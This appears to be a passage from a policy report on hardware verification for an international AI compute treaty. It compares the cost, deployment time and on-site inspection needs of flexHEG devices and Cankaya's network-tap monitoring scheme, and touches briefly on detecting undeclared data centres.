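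| Time | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into new chips | Several years if new chips are needed | Goal of weeks or months |

None of these costs comes from a working system. Petrie and Aarne offer the 5 percent as a rough guess at what developers would tolerate, and think 20 percent might be acceptable with strong political support. Cankaya's figures are also targets. For the 4 million H100s in the table, 1 percent would be $1.2 billion and 10 percent would be $12 billion. Even the higher figure is far below the cost of replacing the chips.

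Time may be a more serious objection than cost. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEGs to the leading chip designs would take one to four years and that new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between about mid-2030 and late 2034. Attaching the devices to existing chips would be quicker, but the devices would be easier to disconnect.

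Harack and colleagues think that monitoring devices outside the chip could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work. That looks optimistic for Cankaya's full design. Cankaya thinks the filter that would remove hidden signals from network traffic must be built in fixed circuitry, and nobody has yet done that. Skilled attackers would also have to test the complete system before either state relied on it. A short deployment time is realistic only if this work happens before a treaty is urgent.

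All three approaches also need people on site. FlexHEG enclosures are meant to resist tampering on their own, but their designers would still want random inspections, at least at first. Cankaya requires continuous monitoring of the outer perimeter, the cables to the network taps, who enters the data centre and what equipment they touch. Sensors would also detect radio or sound signals that bypass the taps, and would send the foreign state only an alarm.

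A state may suspect foreign inspectors of spying, and inspectors may take bribes. Cankaya suggests mixed teams whose members watch one another. The strictest security would apply to the audit room, where foreign computers handle secret data. The room might hold only three racks of equipment, so guarding it would be much easier than guarding a whole data centre to the same standard. Military sites would be harder to inspect because their owners might refuse to admit inspectors.

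Guards at declared sites can't find a hidden data centre. To find one, Harack and colleagues would rely partly on satellite images and intelligence agencies. The flexHEG proposal adds a register of chips and inspections of chip factories.
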